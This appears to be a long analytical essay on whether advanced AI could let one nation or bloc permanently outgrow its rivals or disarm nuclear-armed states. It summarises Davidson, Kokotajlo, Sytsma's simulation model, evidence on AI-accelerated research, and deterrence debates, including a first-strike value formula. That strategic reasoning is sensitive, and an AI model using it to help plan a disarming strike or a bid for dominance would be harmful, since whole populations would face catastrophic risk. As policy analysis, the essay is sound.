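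The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly machines could take over the last human tasks. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects forecasts that AI will raise the level of output by anything from 1 to 45 per cent. These forecasts assume AI replaces only part of human labour. The report also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year.

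Growth of 45 per cent a year would double output in less than two years, but it would not be enough to make one country dominant. If every country grew that fast, their shares of world output would stay the same, so a leader would gain only by starting earlier. If it grew at 45 per cent for five years while the others grew at 3 per cent, its economy would become about five and a half times as large relative to theirs, and that ratio would hold once the others reached the same growth rate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to build more machines would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research. But for growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve as well.

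The acceleration might also be brief. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which AI technology improves ever faster for a while, then grows exponentially at a fast, steady rate until it reaches a ceiling. If economies followed such a path, the leader's share would rise during the acceleration, hold steady during the exponential phase, and fall back as the others reached the ceiling too.

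### Why the bloc needs half of world output

The two blocs in the example above do not trade, but real countries do, and countries that trade extensively grow as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained access to the technology at once, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. According to Davidson, a country or bloc that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output. It can then refuse any trade deal that would end its lead, which gives it a strong bargaining position.

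He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies would qualify. He puts the United States at about 25 per cent of world output, the EU at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These add up to 50.5 per cent, so losing any one of these members would end the majority. Adding South Korea, Taiwan and other rich economies would widen it. According to IMF data charted by Voronoi, a data graphics site, the United States produced 26 per cent of world output and 45 per cent of the output of advanced economies in 2024, which implies that advanced economies together produced about 58 per cent of world output.

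These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for the lower prices of the same goods and services in poorer countries, known as purchasing-power parity, lowers the advanced economies' share of world output. Voronoi's *U.S. Share of GDP (PPP) Rises Among Advanced Economies, Declines Globally* (2024) gives the American share as 16 per cent of world output and 38 per cent of the advanced economies' output, which implies that advanced economies produce only about 42 per cent of the total. The United States is $11.2 trillion ahead of China in 2026 at market rates but 11.7 trillion international dollars behind at purchasing-power parity, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026).

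Market exchange rates are the better measure of what a country can buy abroad. But a bloc that has cut itself off has to build its power stations and robots at home, and purchasing-power parity is probably a better guide to its capacity to do that. By that measure, the proposed bloc produces less than half of world output. Neither measure isolates the industries that would matter most, and a bloc with a minority of output but nearly all advanced chipmaking might still be in the stronger position.

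A leader could also begin with less than half of world output and use AI to rise above it. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up 72 per cent of world output. The precedent is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and other countries still produced 92 per cent of world output in 1900.

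So far, the United States, the leader in AI, is not outgrowing China, its main rival. Statistics Times lists growth forecasts for 2026 of 2.1 per cent for the United States and 4.2 per cent for China. But the Council of Economic Advisers reports that members of Pax Silica averaged 2.5 per cent growth from late 2022 to late 2025, more than twice the average of the G7 group of rich democracies.

### What cutting off trade would cost

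No country makes everything that growth requires. If the United States stopped trading tomorrow, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could expand chip production. Davidson replies that the damage might be temporary and mutual. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half and be on course to outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

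The reply assumes that the break would damage both blocs equally. In the example with outputs of 60 and 40, suppose the break cut the larger bloc's output by two thirds and the smaller bloc's by one third. The larger would then have 20 and the smaller about 27, so the smaller would outgrow the larger. Which side suffered more would depend on whether China could replace the bloc's chips and machines sooner than the bloc could replace China's minerals and manufactured goods. A coalition that includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lose far less chipmaking capacity than the United States would alone.

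Davidson adds that fast growth would make the economic loss short-lived. If output doubled every year, an economy that had shrunk to a third of its size would recover in about 19 months. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, it would take 37 years. Davidson does not settle when a bloc should cut its ties. If it does so before growth takes off, it suffers a large loss for an advantage that may never come, but if it waits, its technology may already have spread.

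### How the technology would spread

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his own argument, because followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make. For example, OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better the longer it computed an answer, and he thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distil models they can rent and reverse-engineer robots they can buy.

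Even without spies or copying, using AI abroad could move industry abroad. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and people who can handle machines, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in a German factory to build advanced robots with the equipment they already have. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany, so each generation would start out spread across the world.

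Competition among the AI companies would determine who profits. A single American company could charge the Germans a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed for the contract, the factory's owners might keep most of the gains. In either case, the German government could tax the production.

A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. When an American company sells a new technology to a foreign one, both gain, but other firms in the buyer's country also learn from it. That learning doesn't hurt the seller, so the seller has no reason to refuse the deal. Banning such sales would make the United States poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of future world output, and Chinese AI companies might make the sales instead.

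The problem is smaller for a bloc than for one country. Germany is an American ally, and robots on German soil would add to the bloc's output. But the bloc would suffer if the same companies made the same deals in India or Brazil, or if German manufacturers sold their robots to China. To prevent this, every member would have to enforce the same restrictions, including those that expected to lose the most trade.

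Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. He doubts that fear of a later split within the bloc would deter it.

American policy does not yet amount to such an effort. It restricts exports of the best chips but encourages companies to sell AI abroad. The Council of Economic Advisers describes technology exports as a way to establish global dominance. Exports can bring in revenue and make customers dependent on American suppliers, but by Davidson's reasoning they would also help those customers keep their share of world output.

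### Whether a head start could replace a large economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, disagreed with Davidson in the online discussion of the essay. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

He argues that copying happens at human speed. If engineers need a year to reverse-engineer a foreign product, and the leader is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, their copy will be behind by what would normally be a century of progress. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems would replace the employees who might sell secrets or move to a rival. As for the robots on German soil, Kokotajlo answered that Europeans once built railways and mines across Africa and India without making those places powerful.

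Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. An engineer with a finished product to examine has more clues than its inventor had, so there is no obvious reason for copying to lag. The two disagreed because Davidson assumed that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or could rent the leader's own, while Kokotajlo assumed that they would not have it in time. Davidson's assumption is more realistic today, when several companies sell similar systems, but Kokotajlo's would be more realistic if one company controlled the best AI and refused to let customers use it for copying.

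They also differed over how fast the physical economy could expand. Davidson expects the burst of progress in AI software to end eventually, and the followers' software would then catch up. The leader must own most of the world's useful factories and machines before then. Suppose it starts with 5 per cent of them and has a six-month lead, while the others do not add to theirs. To pass half, it would have to double its stock more than four times, or about once every six weeks. If the stock took a year to double, the leader would end the six months with about 7 per cent.

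Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later decided that the relevant moment comes after the burst of software progress, when AI would be more capable and machines might multiply faster. That made him take more seriously the possibility that a single company could outgrow the world, though he would still bet against it. Kokotajlo gave more weight to radical inventions, such as microscopic machines that build copies of themselves.

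Existing companies could slow a small leader down further. ASML might reject poor terms from the leader, wait six months, and deal with the second-best AI developer instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it or hiring away its suppliers. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection, and that rebuilding its factories would take many months even with the suppliers' help.

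Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 per cent of the world's compute, but withdrew the example because the United States would have over ten times as much and would catch up quickly. He had to assume instead that the Americans would for some reason need six more months. Lead time depends partly on compute, so a small country is unlikely to have a long lead over a large one. A bloc that already holds most of the world's compute is a much better candidate for such a lead.

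Kokotajlo has defended a version of this view since 2019, when he argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress in AI could still leave one group dominant. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of that post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and adjusted his overall view accordingly.

### Resources in space

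Davidson considers a second route, in which a country claims resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected most of the rest could in principle produce about a billion times as much as the world does now, if it had enough raw materials.

Claiming resources in space would not obviously make a bloc dominant if it was not already. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a bloc with 60 per cent of the world economy would get 60 per cent of the solar system. To increase its share, it would need an advantage from arriving first. Suppose two blocs send up equal numbers of machines that copy themselves once a year, and one bloc launches five years before the other. By the time the second launches, the first has 32 times as many machines and could have occupied most of the best sites.

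Rivals that saw this coming would have strong reason to prevent it while they could. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth, but he leaves open whether the race for space would favour one winner. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids states to appropriate any part of space, so a bloc would find it harder to expand there than to grow at home without breaking international norms.

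Space matters more as a way of keeping a lead. Suppose a bloc reaches 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it approaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth slows and the others catch up. Each side's output then depends mainly on how much energy and material it controls. If the bloc controls only half of the Earth's resources, its share of output falls back towards half. But if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it could keep about 90 per cent of output after losing its technological lead. It would need enough military strength to keep out its rivals, who by then would have equally good spacecraft.

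## A model of when an early lead becomes permanent

Davidson's leading bloc outgrows its rivals because it starts with the larger economy. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) considers two blocs that start out equal. One of them gets ahead in AI for a few months, and its lead then either fades or reinforces itself.

Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage. The leader has one when feedback between the quality of its AI, its use of that AI and the investment it can afford keeps widening its economic lead, until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term describes the direction of the gap more than its size, so a leader only 30 per cent richer than its follower may have a decisive economic advantage if the gap is growing, while one ten times as rich does not if the gap is closing. The advantage does not mean that the leader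 can give the follower orders, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance.

### Four gaps between leader and follower

Each bloc in the model makes a single good with capital, people and AI. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. He compares the blocs in four respects:

- **Technology ($\Delta x$)** is how productive a unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
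- **Deployment ($\Delta z$)** is how much AI labour a bloc has put to work for each person. If an AI worker does as much as a person, a leader with three AI workers per person has four units of labour per person. A follower with one AI worker per person has two, so the leader is ahead by a factor of two.
- **Hardware ($\Delta h$)** is the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
- **Capital ($\Delta\kappa$)** is the stock of other productive assets per person, such as factories and railways.

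Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is then a weighted sum of the others:

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and is deployed 1.5 times as widely. Before the leader builds any extra capital, its income per person is $3^{0.7}$, or about 2.2, times the follower's. Higher productivity then makes more investment worthwhile, and once capital has fully adjusted, the leader's income per person is three times the follower's. Sytsma runs the model both with capital that adjusts immediately and with capital that moves about a tenth of the remaining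 distance to its new level each year.

### How the gaps feed one another

Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps, which a dot marks:

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

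| Coefficient | What it measures | Values Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | How much a temporary head start adds each year to the technology, deployment and hardware gaps | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
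| $\beta$ | How much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Better technology makes AI worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Higher income pays for more data centres, which let the leader run more AI. The $\lambda$ terms usually shrink the lead, because followers copy the leader's discoveries and build their own hardware. If $\lambda_x$ is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years when nothing else affects it.

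Only $\lambda_x$ can be positive. It is positive when better AI speeds up its own improvement by more than copying helps the follower, and Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion.

The terms with "min" and "max" describe a shortage of hardware. A bloc learns only from the AI it runs, so a leader that wants to deploy ten times as much AI as its follower but has only twice the hardware gets the learning advantage of deploying twice as much. The shortage also slows further growth in deployment.

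### When a gap widens by itself

After the head start has faded, $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ are zero. If hardware is plentiful, the first two equations reduce to

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\Delta z, \qquad \Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z$$

Suppose $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both negative, so that each gap would close if it were alone. The technology gap grows only if it gains more from deployment than it loses to copying, which means $\beta\Delta z > |\lambda_x|\Delta x$. The deployment gap grows only if $\rho\,\Delta x > |\lambda_z|\Delta z$. Both can grow together when

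$$\frac{|\lambda_x|}{\beta} < \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x} < \frac{\rho}{|\lambda_z|}$$

A ratio that satisfies this exists only if the left-hand fraction is smaller than the right-hand one. Multiplying out gives Sytsma's condition for instability:

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

A lead of any size eventually widens if the condition holds and closes if it fails. Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four archetypes, sets of coefficients that each represent a different view of AI's future.

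| Archetype | $\beta\rho$ | $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | Gap when hardware is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Widens |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Widens |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI progress stalls and followers catch up quickly. Both $\lambda$ values are −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\rho$ is 0.1. A leader with a gap of 0.5 in both technology and deployment is ahead by a factor of about 1.65 in each. Each year, copying would shrink its technology gap by 0.125, and deployment would add back only 0.025.

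Followers catch up almost as quickly in the development flywheel, where both $\lambda$ values are −0.2. But $\beta$ and $\rho$ are 0.9, so the same leader would lose 0.1 a year from each gap and add 0.45. Both gaps would widen by 70 per cent a year, even though AI does not directly speed up its own improvement.

But in the flywheel case, deployment soon exceeds the available hardware. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens if $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$. In the flywheel case, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap still widens, but at about 15 per cent a year. In the stable gap case, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap slowly closes, though it would have widened with plentiful hardware.

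A hardware shortage can therefore either restrain or protect a leader. The leader uses its higher income to buy data centres that the follower cannot afford, and the AI running in them raises the leader's income further. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. It can protect the leader even if the follower has good models, because the follower has too few machines to run them at scale.

### What the simulations found

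Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma drew the uncertain ones at random and ran the model 4,000 times, following each run for 20 years. He based some of their ranges on history, such as the spread of smartphones for $\lambda_z$, but found no precedent for $\beta$ and $\rho$. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. It is a period of outside advantage, which differs from lead time.

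Sytsma counted how often the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
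| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed. But it made extreme gaps more common, because runs that would have diverged anyway started with a larger lead.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive $\lambda_x$. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took three years.

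He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12 per cent of the explosive cases and 93 per cent of the others. In the explosive cases where it failed, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average.

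A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. Even its strongest version prevented less than 1 per cent of the explosive cases and 19 per cent of the others.

Sytsma's figures only partly support his conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Starting strong denial earlier prevented about 25 per cent of the explosive cases instead of 12, but made little difference in the non-explosive cases. At a fivefold gap, going from weak to strong denial raised the success rate from 3 to 12 per cent in explosive cases and from 30 to 93 per cent in the others.

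### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The most important assumption is the range for $\lambda_x$, which accounts for most of the divergence in the results. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. All of those runs diverge, whatever the other coefficients are. With plentiful hardware, for example, $\lambda_z$ is always negative, so a positive $\lambda_x$ makes $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ negative and therefore less than $\beta\rho$, which is never below zero.

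Separating the two groups is more informative. About 2,500 runs had a positive $\lambda_x$, and 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5 per cent did, and more than half converged. A reader can combine these rates with a different estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 13 per cent of runs would reach a hundredfold gap, and if it is 50 per cent, about 42 per cent would.

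*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in three surveys since 2016, including one from 2023, the typical AI researcher rated the argument for an intelligence explosion 41 to 60 per cent likely to be right. But the surveys asked about the pace of technology in general, not about a leader's margin over its followers.

The top of the range also rests on a doubtful calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of the gain matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of it stays out of the follower's reach:

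$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

This gives the amount by which the technology gap would widen each year. $\lambda_x$ is instead multiplied by the existing gap, so the two are equal only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Adding 0.53 every year would still make the leader's technology a hundred times as good in under nine years if the follower never automated its own research, but the gap would not grow faster and faster, as it does when $\lambda_x$ is positive.

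That difference becomes enormous over 20 years. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, with $\lambda_x$ at 0.25 and no other feedback, it is 11 times as good after five years and about 4,600 times as good after ten. After 20 years the ratio has 45 digits.

No real economy could behave like that, so the model is at best a guide to the early years of a divergence. Sytsma treats his equations as approximations and notes that the gap would level off at some very large size if the follower found it easier to catch up the further it fell behind. The runaway growth probably also explains why lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold adds only about one percentage point to the count, since a run that passes fiftyfold soon passes a hundredfold.

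Many of the other divergent runs diverge only slowly. Between 16 and 38 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, were unstable but stayed below a hundredfold gap. After 20 years the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. A gap of that size requires a growth advantage of about 1.3 percentage points a year, less than China's forecast advantage over the United States in 2026. Sytsma classes these runs as decisive because their gaps would keep growing, but after 20 years the follower would still have ample means to respond.

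The head starts, by contrast, can be very large. At the highest values, 24 months of outside advantage makes the leader's technology and deployment each about seven times the follower's. If capital adjusts at once, the leader's income is then about 55 times the follower's before any feedback has acted. Even average values give a sevenfold income gap after 24 months, though no bloc has such a lead today.

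Denial's small effect in the explosive cases also depends on how strong a policy Sytsma tested. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from $\lambda_x$. Only 12 per cent of the positive values in his range are below 0.06, which is very close to the share of explosive cases that strong denial prevented. A policy that subtracted 0.3 would presumably have prevented far more, but there is no evidence of how much a real policy would subtract.

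It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial against a bloc that makes the world's best chips. China's rare earth controls are the closest real example, but they affect only part of the supply chain. The leading bloc could more easily use denial against the follower, which would widen the gap.

Sytsma leaves out alliances, third countries and most political reactions. The model has only two blocs, so the follower cannot gain by trading with India or the Gulf states, and no member of the leading bloc can leave it. In the model, nobody goes to war and no government taxes or restricts its own AI companies. A follower facing permanent poverty would have strong reasons to seek new partners or threaten the leader, so these omissions probably make divergence look more durable than it would be. But the model also leaves out the leader's ability to recruit allies or sabotage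 a rival, which could make divergence more durable.

The model assumes that AI does whatever its operators intend and can replace people in every task. Both assumptions help the leader. If people remained essential to some tasks, as in the "weak links" argument of Jones and Tonetti, extra AI would add less to output. Sytsma finds that this could change the timing of a decisive economic advantage without ruling one out.

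### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

For $\lambda_x$ to be positive, the growth rate must keep rising as AI improves, and the benefit to the leader must outpace copying by the follower. A one-off speed-up of research in both blocs would not be enough, because it would leave the ratio between their technologies unchanged.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University analyses growth of this kind, including the equation $\dot{A} = kA\log A$, where $A$ is the capability of AI. AI capability could grow this way if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Substituting $x = \log A$ gives $\dot{x} = kx$, so the gap $\Delta x$ between two blocs that follow this equation obeys $\Delta\dot{x} = k\Delta x$. This is Sytsma's technology equation with $\lambda_x = k$ and no other feedback.

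Growth of this kind is faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord argues that this would require the generation time, which is how long AI takes to complete one loop of improving its successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first loop took two years, the second one year and the third six months, infinitely many loops would fit into four years. Real loops have minimum lengths, however. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving the way developers train a large model takes months, and replacing today's lithography could take decades.

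The gap could still widen if Ord's doubts about infinite growth are right, because the leader in Sytsma's model needs only a rising growth rate to pull away. But those doubts make it unlikely that $\lambda_x$ would stay positive for 20 years. Once generation times stopped shrinking, AI would probably settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and $\lambda_x$ would fall to about zero or lower. In the earlier example, a leader with a twofold technology lead and a $\lambda_x$ of 0.25 for five years would end up 11 times ahead and then stop pulling away. The lead would be formidable, but copying could erode it.

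AI companies already use AI heavily in their own work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent in autumn 2025. But writing code is only part of research. If it took 30 per cent of a team's time and AI reduced that to zero, the team would work about 1.4 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the other 70 per cent, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for results.

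In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

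In November 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited investments that the company had chosen six or seven months earlier, according to Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), an Arabic version of the same interview. Kavukcuoglu added that nothing had changed overnight.

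The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and the interview included none. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting new products after a difficult period for the company, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Still, both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may have kept the index rising steadily. Even at a company as rich as Google, teams compete for scarce AI chips, which suggests that hardware still limits how much research it can do.

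The evidence of acceleration is stronger for individual research skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI could choose worthwhile experiments, a skill that people seemed likely to keep for longer than coding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

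The result matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that automated research would accelerate. A laboratory that needs fewer than half as many chips per discovery can make more discoveries with the chips it has. But eight tasks are a small sample, and they do not show that a whole laboratory would speed up by the same amount.

METR measures a broader ability. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, METR put it at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

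Ord thinks time horizons are a poor measure of an intelligence explosion, because they behave like the time between failures. If an AI goes from failing one task in ten to failing one in a thousand, the number of tasks it attempts per failure rises a hundredfold, but its success rate rises only from 90 to 99.9 per cent. If it never failed, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

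Ord also says that measurements over a short period cannot show whether an explosion is under way. If capability grew by 10, 20 and 30 per cent in three successive months, the growth rate would be rising, but later growth could still take many forms. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, since these may show sooner than capability scores how explosive the process can become.

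For now, AI clearly contributes to AI research, but the evidence does not show that the contribution keeps growing fast enough to make $\lambda_x$ positive. Google DeepMind's steady index and the short delay before Chinese models catch up both suggest that it does not, although a constant delay in months would mean a growing gap if progress sped up. However, this evidence comes from before AGI, and Sytsma's model describes what happens once AI can do all human work. The October finding could also soon be out of date, because the skills measured in *TasteVal* are improving quickly.

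## Whether AI could give one side military dominance, and how rivals could stop it

A bloc whose economy outgrew every rival's would still not rule them all, because some of them could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. The United States also has thousands more nuclear warheads, but an invasion would risk nuclear retaliation, and American pressure has not stopped the North Korean weapons programme.

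He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually bid more than one fighting for influence, even if its army is much weaker.

This protection is uneven, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a leader take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or land of marginal importance from a country that has them. A bloc might therefore dominate most of the world's states and still be unable to dictate to China or Russia. To become a single world power by force, it would have to take away their ability to retaliate.

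### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

Nuclear powers deter attack with a second-strike capability, which means weapons that would survive an attack and could then devastate the attacker. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to defeat it:

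- The attacker could destroy every weapon at once, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.
- It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate.
- It could build missile defences that stop nearly everything that survives.

An attacker could combine these, but together they would have to work almost perfectly. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads and missile defences stopped 80 per cent of the remaining 30, six would still get through. A missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if it missed just one submarine.

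*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worth attempting:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $V^*$ is the smallest prize worth striking for, $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and $I$ is the harm the attacker suffers whether or not it succeeds. If $D$ is 100 and $I$ is 1, the prize must be worth about 102 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, 12 when it is 90 per cent, and 2 when it is 99 per cent.

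A leader who trusted an AI's prediction of near-certain success would be far more tempted to attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a prediction without question.

The same paper treats a race to AGI differently because it assumes that AGI under the leader's control brings absolute domination, so no second strike would threaten the winner. If the follower's submarines survived, the nuclear formula would still apply.

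### The argument that superintelligence could do it

The best-known argument that AI could give one side military dominance is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also thinks a lead of a few months could be enough for dominance if an intelligence explosion is fast.

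Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a version of the argument that depends less on exotic inventions. He argues that cost, not physics, has made a disarming strike infeasible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a defender who tries to keep up will go broke. But if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost only $100,000, and the side with the missiles could not afford to keep up. The leader in AI could also afford enough satellites and underwater drones to watch its rival's forces continuously.

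Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but in his example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the leader would then need a larger budget to win.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend about 50 to 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and materials, where Pimpale expects cheaper components and less white-collar work but does not assume better robots.

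He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival whose AI was only a few months behind, as China's public models are now, would soon get many of the same savings. The argument is much stronger if the leader has already pulled far ahead through an intelligence explosion.

### Why countermeasures might preserve deterrence

Fearon replies that a threatened state would react. Winter-Levy and Lalwani examined each part of a nuclear force and found that AI could help an attacker against all of them, but that the defender had countermeasures, many of them cheap.

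| Target | How AI might help an attacker | How a rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combining faint signals from many sensors | Quieter vessels, decoys, patrols in protected home waters |
| Mobile launchers | Searching satellite images faster than analysts can | Netting, decoys, more frequent movement |
| Command systems | Finding flaws in software | Separate backup networks, deep bunkers, standing orders to retaliate |
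| Missiles in flight | Telling warheads from decoys | More missiles, more decoys, other means of delivery |

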